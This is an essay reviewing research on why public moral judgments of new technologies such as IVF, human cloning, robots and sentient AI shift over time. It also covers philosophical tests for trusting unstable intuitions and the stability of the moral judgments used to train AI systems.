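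Condemnation can also weaken when people repeatedly hear about the same wrong, even if the wrong becomes no more common. Psychologists call this the moral repetition effect. In *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Raunak Pillai and colleagues texted 607 US adults headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. After 15 days, participants rated the acts in the repeated headlines as less unethical than acts they had not read about before.

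Repetition seems to soften moral judgment by reducing anger. Vanderbilt University (2023) reports that participants felt less angry about the repeated headlines, and that the less anger they felt, the less unethical they judged the act described. Repetition also made the headlines seem more true. These two effects could move opinion of AI in different directions. Someone who keeps reading that chatbots harm teenagers may become more certain that it happens but less outraged by it.

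### Arguments about harm and fairness

The causes described so far would push people towards accepting whatever is spreading. Pontus Strimling and colleagues propose that the content of the debate determines which way opinion moves. Their theory starts from the finding that nearly everyone cares about harm and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to authority, loyalty and purity. An argument that appeals to harm or fairness can therefore persuade people across the political spectrum, but one that appeals to purity persuades only some of them. Over many years of debate, more people should switch towards the side with the better harm and fairness arguments than away from it.

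A calculation shows how this could produce a slow trend. Suppose half the public approves of a practice, and each year 2% of its opponents and 1% of its supporters change their minds. Approval would reach about 54% after ten years and eventually level off at 67%, where equal numbers switch in each direction. If both rates were 1.5%, just as many people would switch in the first year, but approval would stay at 50%.

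Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* describes a test of the theory on 74 issues. Positions more strongly connected to arguments about harm and fairness were more likely to gain support, and gained it faster. Strimling gives the example of same-sex marriage, whose supporters appeal to fairness while its opponents appeal to authority and purity. Opinion on euthanasia moves more slowly because both sides have powerful arguments. *Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) adds liberty to the influential concerns and extends the theory to 33 issues in 94 societies.

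The theory also depends on an assumption about how arguments change individual minds. Jansson and Strimling (2025) tested this assumption in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* by giving 375 people moral arguments on nine issues, and found some support for it. However, reading an argument once in a survey is very different from being exposed to decades of public debate. The 74 trends show that the theory predicts which opinions spread, but something else that favours the same positions, such as rising levels of education, might explain the trends.

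### Lasting change or new generations

All these causes work by changing individuals' minds. Public opinion can also shift through cohort replacement, as younger generations replace older ones, without anyone changing their mind. Kiley and Vaisey devised a test to distinguish these two processes. It requires interviewing the same person three times, because two interviews cannot show whether a change lasted.

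Take someone who opposes abortion after rape in the first interview and supports it in the second. If the person has really changed their mind, the second answer is the better guide to the third. If the person has a settled view and merely wavers from one interview to the next, both earlier answers are equally good guides. Kiley and Vaisey combine the two possibilities in one equation:

third answer = α + φβ × (second answer) + (1 − φ)β × (first answer)

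Here β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, α is a constant, and φ is the share of the prediction that comes from the second answer. A φ of 0.5 means people return to a settled view, and values closer to 1 mean changes persist.

When asked about abortion after rape, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all of them had only been wavering, about half, or 129, should have kept the new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the difference of 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as the sign of lasting change. That figure is slightly too low, because some of the people who truly changed are already among the expected 129. If everyone who truly changed kept the new answer and half of the others did, then about 37 people, or 1.6% of the sample, changed for good. By either estimate, most of the changes were not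 lasting.

The test found no lasting change in 75 of the 183 survey items. By contrast, all six questions on gay rights showed some lasting change between 2006 and 2014, when prominent politicians were also changing their positions. Support for legalising marijuana grew over the same period, but mainly because younger people replaced older ones.

The test has two limits that matter for new technology. If the whole population's opinion moves by the same amount, the constant α absorbs the shift, so φ would not register a uniform cooling towards robots. A high φ can also reflect a change in the world rather than a change of mind. Confidence in the executive branch of the US government had the highest φ of any item, but only because a new president took office between two of the interviews. The same problem could arise with questions about AI.

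Four years may also be too short to capture the events that change people's attitudes. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six long-running panels and points to growing evidence that attitudes change after major transitions in adult life. Infertility, or the birth of a grandchild through IVF, could well be such an event. But *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* says researchers largely agree that lasting change is uncommon in adulthood.

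### Perceived threat

People who feel threatened by a group may become less willing to extend concern or rights to it. For AI, this would be a different process from learning that it is dangerous. Danger is a good reason to restrict a technology, but it doesn't affect whether a sentient AI would matter for its own sake, just as being dangerous doesn't make a dog feel less pain.

The experimental evidence comes from relations between human groups. *Information about the US racial demographic shift triggers concerns about anti-White discrimination* reports an experiment with 176 participants in three groups. One group read that the United States was becoming more racially diverse, a second read about people moving from place to place, and a third read about the same demographic change as the first but also learned that White Americans would keep their high status. The first group took more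 conservative policy positions than the second, a difference that accounted for about 4% of the variation in views. The third group's answers were close to the second's. The threat to status therefore seems to have mattered more than the demographic facts.

This is weak evidence for a claim about machines. The participants gave their views on policy rather than on whose interests count, and nobody appears to have published an experiment that makes people feel more threatened by AI and then measures their concern for its welfare.

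### Predictions for the four records

If each cause worked alone, it would predict the following changes.

| Cause | IVF (approval rose) | Human cloning (little net change) | Robots in Europe (opinion fell) | Sentient AI (concern fell) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from evidence | Up as healthy births accumulate | No change | Depends on what people learn | Depends on what people learn |
| Rationalisation | Up soon after arrival | No change | Up | Unclear |
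| Existence and long standing | Up | No change | Up | Unclear |
| Commonness | Up | No change | Up | Unclear |
| Repeated news | Up | Up | Unclear | Unclear |
| Harm and fairness arguments | Up | Depends on the weight of risks to the child | Down if job losses dominate the debate | Up |
| Cohort replacement | Up slowly | Unclear | Almost no change | Little change in five years |
| Perceived threat | No change | No change | Down | Down |

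Nearly every possible cause would make approval of IVF rise, so the rise does little to show which one was responsible. The early fall in Australian approval is more informative. IVF already existed by then and was becoming more common, so rationalisation, existence and commonness should all have raised approval. Learning can explain the fall if people learned something new from bad publicity.

The same three causes fail most clearly to explain European opinion of robots. Robots became more common and had been around for longer, but people liked them less. Smiley and Fisher's results also suggest that older people should have been warier of robots, but age made almost no difference in Europe. Familiarity may still have improved opinion while something else lowered it more, but in that case the trend isn't evidence that familiarity helps.

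Europeans became less comfortable with robots at work but slightly more comfortable with robotic surgery. A general reaction to robots cannot explain this difference either. People must have been responding to particular uses, either because they felt their jobs were threatened or because they had learned something about what robots do well. Views were slightly more favourable in countries with more unemployment, which is evidence against the job-threat explanation.

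Opinion about human cloning has changed little, as most of these causes predict, but they predict this only because no cloned person exists. Cloned animals exist, and animal cloning has still not gained acceptance. This is weak evidence against existence bias, because few people knowingly encounter cloned animals. Repeated news should also have dulled condemnation of human cloning, but over 25 years it did not. Pillai's finding may not apply here, because the headlines in that study described wrongs that companies had already committed, while news about cloning mostly concerned something that might happen. There may also have been too little cloning news in recent years to have this effect.

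The fall in concern for sentient AI is hard to use as a test of existence bias because it is unclear what the status quo is. The bias should make people more favourable to AI if the status quo is a world full of AI, but less willing to grant it protection if the status quo is a world in which people use AI as a tool and owe it nothing. The second interpretation fits the surveys, but it is easy to choose once the result is known. Explanations based on commonness and rationalisation have the same problem.

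The theory of harm and fairness arguments more firmly predicts that concern for sentient AI would grow, because the case for protecting such an AI is that it could suffer, which is an argument about harm. This prediction seems to be wrong. Strimling could answer that the public debate was mostly about harm to humans. To check this, researchers would have to measure which arguments people connect with each side. Five years may also be too short to test a theory about change over decades.

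Perceived threat is the explanation that best fits the AIMS surveys, in which concern for sentient AI fell as more Americans came to expect it to harm humans. But two trends moving together over five years is weak evidence that one caused the other. If threat reduces concern, the Prolific sample, which felt less threatened than the regular AIMS sample, should have shown more concern, but it showed less. The samples differ in other ways, so this comparison does not refute the theory, but threat cannot be the only influence.

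No single cause accounts for all four records. Most plausibly, evidence of safety, growing familiarity and younger generations raised approval of IVF, while threat and unwelcome experiences lowered opinion of robots and AI. This doesn't explain why familiarity helped in one case and not in the others. A likely reason is that IVF greatly benefits the people who use it and places almost no burden on anyone else, whereas a robot or an AI system may benefit an employer while harming a worker.

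### What would separate the causes

Every IVF birth made the practice more common, better established and more clearly safe at the same time. National polling trends therefore cannot separate the effects of these changes on public opinion, however many years they cover.

In an experiment, researchers could describe a fertility treatment and vary three facts independently: whether it is common or rare, whether doctors introduced it 5 or 40 years ago, and whether the children are known to be healthy or nobody has studied them yet. If people who read that the children were healthy still approved more when the treatment was common, something other than reassurance about safety would have to explain the difference. About 3,100 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect of each fact.

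Differences in timing could also help. Suppose one state legalises a practice and approval there rises from 50% to 56%, while approval in a neighbouring state without the law rises from 50% to 52%. The law then accounts for about 4 points, if opinion in the two states would otherwise have moved by the same amount. If the 4 points appeared in the week the law took effect, before anyone had used the practice, rationalisation would be the likely cause. A gradual rise that followed the number of users would suggest commonness or evidence.

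Research on AI lacks repeated interviews with the same people. Interviewing each person at least three times could show whether the people who came to feel threatened are the ones who lost concern, which change came first, and whether the changes lasted. Interviewers should also ask respondents what they picture when they read "sentient AI", to show how much of the decline comes from a change in how they understand the question.

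### From minutes to decades

Most of the experiments measured opinion within minutes of showing people something. Laurin's studies followed people for days or weeks, and Pillai's lasted 15 days. The trends in opinion of IVF and cloning cover more than twenty years. An experiment can show that a cause can change judgments, but not how often people encounter it in ordinary life or whether its effect lasts. Kiley and Vaisey found that most changes in people's answers did not last, which gives some reason to doubt that the experimental effects do.

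The size of an experimental effect is also a poor guide to its importance. A message that raises approval by 10 points for a week won't affect a survey a year later, while an influence that adds a lasting half point every year raises approval by 10 points in two decades. Small effects may also grow as they spread, because each person who comes to approve of a practice makes approval look more common to everyone else. An ordinary experiment would almost certainly miss the half-point effect, since detecting it reliably would take more than 300,000 participants.

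## Whether unstable intuitions are evidence about right and wrong

Explaining why opinion changed does not settle whether the earlier or the later view was right. Someone who learns that first judgments about new things often change still has to decide how much to trust their own. They might give those judgments little weight, or try to judge by the standards they expect to hold later.

### The argument from instability

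The case for giving early judgments little weight has three premises:

1. People's judgments about a new kind of entity often shift after it arrives.
2. The shifts come largely from factors that do not bear on how people should treat the entity, such as how long it has existed.
3. A judgment that would have been different if such factors had been different is weak evidence.

If all three are true, present judgments about new entities are weak evidence of what is right.

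Some judgments do not shift. Americans have condemned human cloning for decades, although no cloned child has yet been born, which is the event expected to change their minds. Even a stable judgment could be wrong, since whole societies accepted slavery for centuries. Approval of IVF rose over time while approval of robots and AI fell, and these cases are enough to support the claim that intuitions about new entities often shift. Someone who knows only that an entity is new can expect opinion to change, but cannot tell in which direction.

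Other shifts come from learning. Evidence that children born through IVF were healthy gave people who had worried about birth defects a good reason to change their minds. People can also learn that an old concept no longer fits. Mechanical ventilators, which came into use in the early 1950s, could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had stopped working. *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022) describes the confusion that followed. The neurologist C. Miller Fisher said of the comatose patients he saw in 1955 that "we had no language to describe them". In 1957 anaesthetists asked Pope Pius XII for guidance. He left it to doctors to define death, and two American newspapers drew opposing conclusions about whether doctors could withdraw treatment.

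In 1968 a Harvard committee proposed criteria for brain death, which most doctors soon accepted. Surgeons could then take organs from patients whom earlier doctors would not have considered dead, although the rule that donors must be dead had not changed. This change looks more like learning than like getting used to something, because people had spent over a decade working out what to say about a case their concepts did not cover. But the demand for organs, which is irrelevant to whether a patient is dead, may also have contributed. Critics have accused the committee of giving it too much weight, and some members did want criteria that would not hold back transplantation.

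The claim that shifts come "largely" from irrelevant factors is the weakest part of the argument. Experiments show that such factors can change people's judgments, but national trends do not show how much each one contributed. Deciding which factors are irrelevant also takes moral judgment. Kass would call the fading of repugnance a loss of insight. Someone who thinks relationships create obligations might say that living with a robot for ten years changes what its owner owes it, in which case familiarity is relevant.

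### How far a distortion weakens a judgment

A hypothetical calculation shows how much evidence a distorted judgment can still provide. Suppose irrelevant influences settle half of all first judgments about new practices, and lead to condemnation 80% of the time whether or not the practice is wrong. The other half of the judgments are correct 90% of the time. The probability that a person condemns a practice is then

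- if it is wrong: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85
- if it is permissible: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

Someone who starts at even odds and then hears one person condemn the practice should be about 65% confident that it is wrong (0.85/(0.85 + 0.45)). Without the irrelevant influences, the figure would be 90%. The judgment is still evidence, though weak. Polling a thousand people would provide less evidence than a thousand independent judgments, because the same influences probably act on most of them.

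Approval is stronger evidence in this example because the person approved even though the influences favoured condemnation. It raises confidence that the practice is permissible to 0.55/(0.55 + 0.15), or about 79%. If novelty makes people hostile, early approval of IVF was better evidence than early condemnation.

If the practice has instead been common for thirty years, and the irrelevant influences lead to approval 80% of the time, the figures are reversed. Approval is now the weaker evidence, at 65%, and continued condemnation the stronger, at 79%. The argument from instability thus undermines later judgments as much as earlier ones, and cannot show that the later ones are better. Anyone who prefers the later ones must also argue that people pick up relevant information faster than new distortions. That may be true of IVF, where thousands and then millions of children were born. It is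 much less obvious for chatbots, whose users learn mainly what the products are like to talk to.

People still have reason to be modest about both early and late judgments. But this modesty could go too far, since nearly every practice that people now accept is old or common. A person who distrusted every judgment that a practice's age or commonness might have influenced would have few left to reason with.

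### Adopting the view one expects to hold

The argument from expected change has a stronger conclusion, which is that if you can foresee the view you will hold once you are better informed, you should adopt it now. For example, a patient who knew that tomorrow's test would show an infection should believe today that they are infected.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a formal principle of this kind in 1984 and called it Reflection. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, writes it as

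Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

A person's credence in a claim is how strongly they believe it, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the supposition that they will later have credence r in the claim, they should have credence r in it now. It follows that their present credence should equal the average of the credences they might later have, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone thinks there is a 75% chance that they will end up 80% confident that a practice is permissible, and a 25% chance that they will end up 20% confident. Their confidence today should be 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 65%.

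In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, van Fraassen (1995) argues that a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions they think they may come to have. He imagines a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news, even though the forecaster's own manual guarantees that the morning forecast will be below 20%, whatever data arrive overnight. The evening forecast is plainly flawed because 50% is outside the range of possible morning forecasts.

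He applies similar reasoning to values. A boy named Pierino values one block as much as three marbles, but knows that in a year he will value one marble as much as three blocks. If he sells three marbles for one block now and buys them back in a year for nine blocks, he loses eight blocks, though each trade seems fair to him when he makes it. Van Fraassen no longer wanted to rest his case on arguments about sure losses, and the story does not show that Pierino's later values are the right ones. Pierino could also avoid the loss by promising now never to make the second trade, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he did not trust what he would want when he heard the Sirens.

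Briggs collects cases in which following Reflection would be foolish. In one, from David Christensen, you are about to take a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Your future confidence is not evidence that you can fly. In another, from Patrick Maher, a magician is so eloquent that he will convince you he knows how a coin landed, though you are now only 90% sure that he does.

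Briggs's own example is the closest to moral change. You do not know whether God exists, and you are considering a doctorate at a university where all the professors think people may choose what to believe. You think it 90% likely that you would become a believer there. Enrolling would still not be evidence that God exists, because your belief would come from a change in your standard for believing things.

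Briggs therefore adds the condition that you should obey Reflection only if you are certain that you will learn true evidence and update on it in the standard way. Updating in the standard way means that after learning E, your credence in A equals the credence you previously had in A on the supposition that E is true. If you are nearly certain that you will meet this condition, you should come close to obeying. Beardman (2013), in *A non-factualist defense of the reflection principle*, reports a general consensus that the principle does not give the future self this authority when the person is not ideally rational. To have it, the later view must be better informed, and the person must reach it by weighing new evidence in a way they would endorse today.

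This condition separates two kinds of forecast about public morality. In 1978, a woman who objected to IVF only because of the risk of birth defects, and who had good reason to expect reassuring test results, could reasonably have begun to approve of it before the results came in. Ronald Bailey's prediction that most people will accept the first healthy human clone is harder to use. If they accept it because the child's health answers their objection, the prediction carries some weight for anyone with the same objection, but if they have just got used to the idea, the prediction carries no more weight than the drug does.

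Even a good forecast may add little, because any grounds you already have for expecting favourable evidence are themselves evidence, and you could have weighed them without thinking about your future opinion. A forecast helps most when it draws on something you have not considered, such as the views of people who have already had the relevant experience. Reflection also concerns one person's own later beliefs, whereas cohort replacement means that the future public will include people not yet born, who may weigh the same evidence by standards that nobody now holds.

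### The reversal test

If nobody can rely on future opinion, people can at least look for particular biases in their present judgments. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to detect status quo bias, which it defines as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo.

They cite a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Customers in each group chose among six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they already had and 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred what they had and 5.8% preferred the more reliable service at its higher price. The groups may have differed in what they needed, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if most customers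 in both already had the service that suited them best.

The test applies to proposals to change a quantity, such as human intelligence or life span. Someone who thinks increasing it would have bad consequences overall is asked whether decreasing it would be bad too. If they say yes, they must believe the present level is a local optimum, meaning a small change in either direction would make things worse. Most possible levels are not local optima, so they need to explain why the present one is. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

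Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often give a good reason for keeping things as they are. Evolution may have fixed the ratio of heart size to body size at about the best level. Making everyone four inches taller would mean replacing clothes, vehicles and buildings for no obvious benefit. A change may also risk large losses with little prospect of gain. They argue that none of these reasons justifies rejecting a safe and affordable way to increase intelligence.

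Bostrom and Ord add a second test to account for the drawbacks of transition. Suppose a poison in the water supply threatens to cause mild brain damage, and a permanent gene therapy would raise intelligence just enough to offset the damage. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and people will become more intelligent than they were before it appeared unless somebody intervenes. Hardly anyone would want to add more poison to prevent that. Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong initial case for the therapy even where there was never any poison.

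Kass's worry that cloning would give parents too much control over what their children are like can be tested, because control comes in degrees. Parents already have some through their choice of partner, the timing of pregnancy and the screening of embryos, so we can ask whether it would be better if they had less. Kass can say yes, since he thinks the trouble had already begun with IVF. Bostrom and Ord make a similar point about the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes genetic enhancement. His view may pass the test because he seems to want parents to have less influence than they do now.

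The test is a bigger problem for the many Americans who welcome IVF and condemn cloning. If they object to the control cloning would give parents, they have to explain why the amount parents have now is about right. They could answer that cloning would increase that control enormously, since parents would choose the child's entire genome. This is a fair reply, since Bostrom and Ord concede that their test is less decisive for very large changes. A larger change spans a wider range of levels, so the best level is more likely to lie somewhere between the old level and the new one.

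The test assesses consequences, so it does not directly address other objections to cloning, such as the claim that copying a person wrongs the child however well the child's life goes. It also helps little in deciding whether an embryo or an organoid has moral status, because that question is about what the entity is, not how much of something there should be. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that opponents of enhancement could accuse its supporters of favouring things because they are new, and the test does not detect that bias.

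### Reflective equilibrium and Singer's objection

The reversal test corrects one bias at a time, while reflective equilibrium, the method John Rawls made famous, is a way to examine a person's moral views as a whole. The person starts with considered judgments about particular cases and looks for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise whichever they find less credible, and continue until their principles and judgments agree. In the "wide" version, the principles must also fit the person's other beliefs, including those about psychology and society.

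Someone who approves of IVF but thinks it wrong to destroy embryos might learn that clinics routinely destroy them. They might then decide that early embryos matter less than they had thought, approve of IVF only when doctors fertilise one egg at a time, or turn against IVF altogether. The method requires them to resolve the conflict but does not determine how.

Reflective equilibrium already discounts some unstable intuitions, because many survey answers about novel entities would not count as considered judgments. In the wide version, people who learn that they tend to favour whatever is common can also treat that as a reason to trust some of their judgments less. The method works less well when a firm judgment has an irrelevant cause that nobody has noticed, because the judgment will pass as considered and may then shape the principles.

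Philosophers often reject an ethical theory because it implies something that seems intuitively wrong. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer questions this practice, drawing on research into the brain and the evolution of moral feeling. Most people think it wrong to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five others, but acceptable to flip a switch that diverts the trolley towards one person. Singer argues that human ancestors could kill one another only at close range, so people evolved a strong aversion to doing that and none to flipping switches. He sees no clear reason to give an intuition any authority if it is left over from this history. In *Intuitions, heuristics, and utilitarianism* (2005), he adds that moral judgments often rely on heuristics, or mental shortcuts, and rejects reflective equilibrium as a basis for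 testing moral theories.

This criticism seems especially apt for novel entities. Our ancestors never encountered clones, embryos in dishes or talking machines, so people's feelings about them must come from responses that developed for other things. A shortcut that worked well enough for familiar things may fail for unfamiliar ones.

An evolutionary origin does not show that a judgment is false. Evolution presumably also explains why people think suffering is bad, and Singer does not want to give up that judgment. Sandberg (2011) defends reflective equilibrium against him partly by examining the method Singer used in *Practical Ethics*. If Singer relies on some basic judgments, such as that one person's suffering matters as much as another's, he needs a way to tell which judgments to trust. A reasonable way is to compare them with one another and with what psychologists know about their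 causes, which is roughly what wide reflective equilibrium requires.

Singer's evidence is therefore more useful within the method than as a reason to abandon it. It gives people grounds to distrust particular intuitions whose causes they understand, but nobody yet understands the causes of most intuitions about novel entities well enough to judge them this way.

### When a technology changes the standards

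Philosophers of technology have studied moral change more directly. In 2009 Tsjalling Swierstra, Dirk Stemerding and Marianne Boenink proposed that morality usually consists of routines that people follow without noticing. When a new technology disturbs a routine, people start to argue about what they had taken for granted, and they may then settle into a new routine. A common example is the contraceptive pill, which American regulators approved in 1960. It gave women a more reliable way to have sex without becoming pregnant, and public discussion came to emphasise autonomy and privacy more and chastity less.

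Nickel and colleagues find this account incomplete. Routines can change without upheaval, as when a person moves to another country and adapts to its customs. People may also be unsettled by the mere possibility of a technology, such as human cloning, before it changes any routine. They argue that the account leaves out moral uncertainty, the distressing state of not knowing which values apply or how. People respond with moral inquiry, a shared search for new concepts and rules in which agreement is still possible.

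They also found that uncertainty was greatest among people who had to decide whether to use a technology, such as students considering the pill or doctors with comatose patients. People further from the decision mostly took sides in a public controversy. If this holds generally, opinion polls mainly record the views of people who have never had to think the question through. People who have faced the decision may make better-informed judgments, but they also have a stake in the answer.

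The home pregnancy test met both factual concerns and moral disapproval. When it appeared in the late 1970s, some medical professionals opposed it, and one had warned in 1976 that such kits were "potentially dangerous" without legislation. The complicated early kits gave some basis to the worry that women would misread the result. But health officials and magazines also hinted that women who bought the test were promiscuous. Improving the kit could not have answered that attitude, which faded with the success of the movement for women's reproductive rights.

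In *The normative significance of future moral revolutions* (2022), Danaher and Hopster identify eight ways of responding to the prospect that morality will change radically again, and deliberately endorse none of them. The responses vary with how certain people are about the change, whether they are deciding what to do or what to believe, and their ethical and metaethical assumptions. Someone who thinks moral truths exist independently of opinion can treat future views as possible discoveries, while someone who thinks each society makes its own morality has less reason to defer to a society that does not exist yet. Uncertainty about future standards is more useful for deciding what to do than for deciding what to believe. Even a person who has no idea what later generations will think has a reason to avoid choices those generations could not reverse.

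A further difficulty is that if a technology helps to create the values by which people later judge it, it also helps to create their approval. People who grew up with the pill, for example, might have approved of it whether or not the new values were an improvement. Someone in 1960 who forecast their approval could not have used that forecast to decide whether to welcome the pill, just as becoming a believer at Briggs's university would not show that God exists.

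### Telling progress from drift

Future standards deserve deference only if they are better. The Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association, 2021) separates two questions that arguments about moral progress often treat as one: what would count as progress, and whether it has happened. Surveys and historical records can help answer the second question, but only once the first is settled.

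The word "drift" has two meanings. The bioethicist Robert Baker uses it for moral change that no reformers set out to bring about, in contrast to reform and revolution. In debates about progress, it more often means change without improvement. A change can be drift in one sense but not the other, since a campaign can make a society's morality worse and unplanned change can make it better.

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell give one of the fullest accounts of moral progress. They include better compliance with sound moral rules, better moral concepts, and the recognition of moral status in beings that people had wrongly excluded. They also include ceasing to condemn what is not wrong, as when people stopped regarding all lending at interest as a sin, and coming to condemn harmful conduct that people once tolerated. On their account, either accepting or condemning a new practice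 could be progress or decline, contrary to the common assumption that progress always means greater permissiveness.

However, the list relies heavily on words such as "proper" and "wrongly", which presuppose moral judgments. If people came to accept human cloning, this would be a proper removal of condemnation only if cloning were in fact permissible. People can use the list to see what kind of improvement to look for, but they still need a moral argument to decide whether a given change is an improvement.

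Buchanan and Powell also argue that people tend to draw their moral circle more tightly when they feel threatened and more widely when they feel secure. Americans' concern for sentient AI declined after a rise in fear, and if fear caused the decline, that is some reason to distrust it. Even then, the earlier view may not have been correct, since the higher concern of 2021 might have come partly from sympathetic robots in films.

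A sceptic can reply that progress is an illusion that every generation would have. Imagine a society whose moral opinions are all yes-or-no answers, each with a 10% chance of flipping at random in every generation. On average, people would agree with their parents' generation on 90% of questions, with the generation five back on 66%, and with the one ten back on 55%. Looking at history, they would see their ancestors getting steadily closer to what they consider the truth, although the changes were random. Their descendants would see the same pattern and think of them as further from the truth.

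The calculation shows that moral progress cannot be measured by agreement with present opinion. It does not show that all moral change is random, and actual change often isn't, because people give reasons and respond to evidence. A fairer test is whether people who held the old view would have accepted the new one by their own standards if they had known what later generations learned. Some opponents of IVF in 1978 would easily have met this test, because they wanted to wait for evidence about birth defects and had therefore said in advance what would change their minds. But nearly half of the women who disapproved of IVF called it unnatural, and evidence that the children were healthy need not have persuaded them. Whether the later public was right to stop caring about naturalness depends on whether it matters morally, which cannot be determined from polls.

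## What AI systems learn from moral judgments made at one moment

Polls cannot show which changes in moral opinion are improvements, but developers who train AI systems on moral judgments have to choose which judgments to use. They usually collect these judgments once, which works well only if people would give much the same answers later. Psychologists have tested whether answers stay the same by asking people the same moral questions again after a few days. Other researchers have compared language models with decades of survey data.

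### Asking the same people again

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people, nearly all British, six dilemmas in which one person's death would save five others. One was the footbridge case that Peter Singer discusses. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", and rated it again 6 to 8 days later. The researchers changed the characters' names so fewer people would recognise the stories.

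On average, 14% of participants moved from one side of the scale to the other on a given dilemma, with a range from 8% to 20% across dilemmas. These reversals were large, averaging 3.56 points on a scale six points long. Over the six dilemmas, 54% of participants reversed themselves at least once. This is close to the roughly 59% expected if reversals were spread randomly across participants, so the instability was not confined to a few careless people.

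Some of these people may have thought the matter over and changed their minds for good reasons. To find out, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong questioned 241 of them a third time. Only 16% said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Scores on tests of open-mindedness and reflection hardly predicted who would switch. People who had reversed a judgment between the first two rounds were also more likely to reverse it in the third, with odds about five times as high as other people's. The researchers take this as a sign that most of the changes did not last. This evidence is limited, because the odds do not show how many of the new answers lasted, and people who are torn will keep crossing the midpoint even if others have changed their minds for good.

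The correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.66, which is within the range of 0.46 to 0.82 that two earlier studies found for a questionnaire about general moral statements. This suggests that the dilemmas don't greatly exaggerate how unstable moral judgment is, even though they are meant to be hard. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) likewise found that judgments about dilemmas were about as stable as answers to two moral questionnaires.

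Part of the instability may be measurement error, for example when someone misreads a story or doesn't take it seriously. A psychologist studying how people judge in real life has to separate these errors from actual wavering. The distinction matters less to a developer, because the errors end up in the training data too.

### Who should get the kidney

In sacrificial dilemmas, people choose between acting and doing nothing. AI developers more often have people choose between two options, such as picking the better of two chatbot answers. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested that format by describing two fictional patients and asking which should receive the only available kidney. Participants took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Some pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features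 shuffled.

In the larger of two experiments, which analysed data from 52 people, participants gave their usual answer about 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, but only 86% to 88% of the time when opinion was divided. Only five of the 52 were perfectly consistent on all six repeated pairs. Misclicks probably explain little of this inconsistency, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back to change it in fewer than 2% of cases.

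Haste does not seem to be the main reason people's answers varied either, since on the divided cases they took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one case). Their answers were least stable when the two patients were nearly equal under the priorities implied by their other choices. Many people would describe an unfamiliar moral question as a close call too.

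Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a much larger version. Of 1,410 people who took part, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions. In each session they judged 60 pairs of patients, who differed in eight ways:

- number of dependent children
- years of life the transplant would add
- drinking before the diagnosis
- past violent crimes
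- obesity
- hours of work they could do afterwards
- time on the waiting list
- the chance that their body would reject the kidney

Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, so each participant saw them between six and ten times.

Keswani and colleagues summarise a person's consistency on a repeated pair as

response stability = (showings on which the person gave their most frequent answer) / (all showings)

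Someone who chose patient A in 8 of 10 showings has a response stability of 0.8 and an instability of 0.2. The lowest possible stability is 0.5, but answering by coin toss would average about 0.62 over ten showings, because one side usually comes up more often by luck.

On average, participants gave an answer other than their most frequent one between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the advantages were evenly split. People who took more features into account were also less consistent.

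These percentages understate how often two answers from the same person conflict. The participant who chose A in 8 of 10 showings gave conflicting answers in 16 of the 45 possible pairs of showings, or 36%. The 14% in the study of dilemmas measures conflict between two occasions, so it indicates steadier judgments than 14% instability would in the kidney study.

Fewer than a third of the people who started Keswani's study completed three sessions and passed the checks. Those who did were probably more conscientious than the rest, so raters a developer hires for a single session could well be less consistent than they were. But the participants were members of the public judging invented patients, and transplant doctors may have firmer views.

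### Does the way of deciding change?

The repeated pairs show whether people change particular answers. Keswani and colleagues also measured model stability, their term for how consistently a participant weighed the patients' features across sessions. For each session, they fitted a simple statistical model that used the eight features to reproduce that participant's 60 choices. They used the models from two sessions to predict the person's choices for 10,000 random pairs of patients, counted how often the predictions agreed, and corrected for chance agreement. If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, the score is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A score of 1 means that the predictions are identical, and 0 means that they agree no more often than expected by chance.

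Scores were slightly lower when more time had passed between the sessions (a correlation of −0.12). Some disagreement would appear even if nobody changed, because 60 choices are too few to determine a person's priorities exactly. Boerstler's team had estimated how much by simulating a person who always applied the same rule. In the larger experiment, models of different sessions of this simulated person agreed on about 89% of all possible comparisons. The figure was 80% for models of a real participant's different sessions and 73% for models of two different people. Real participants' consistency was therefore about midway between that of the simulated person and the agreement between two different people. The comparison is rough because the models of different people used all their sessions, and so more data.

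### What instability does to predictions

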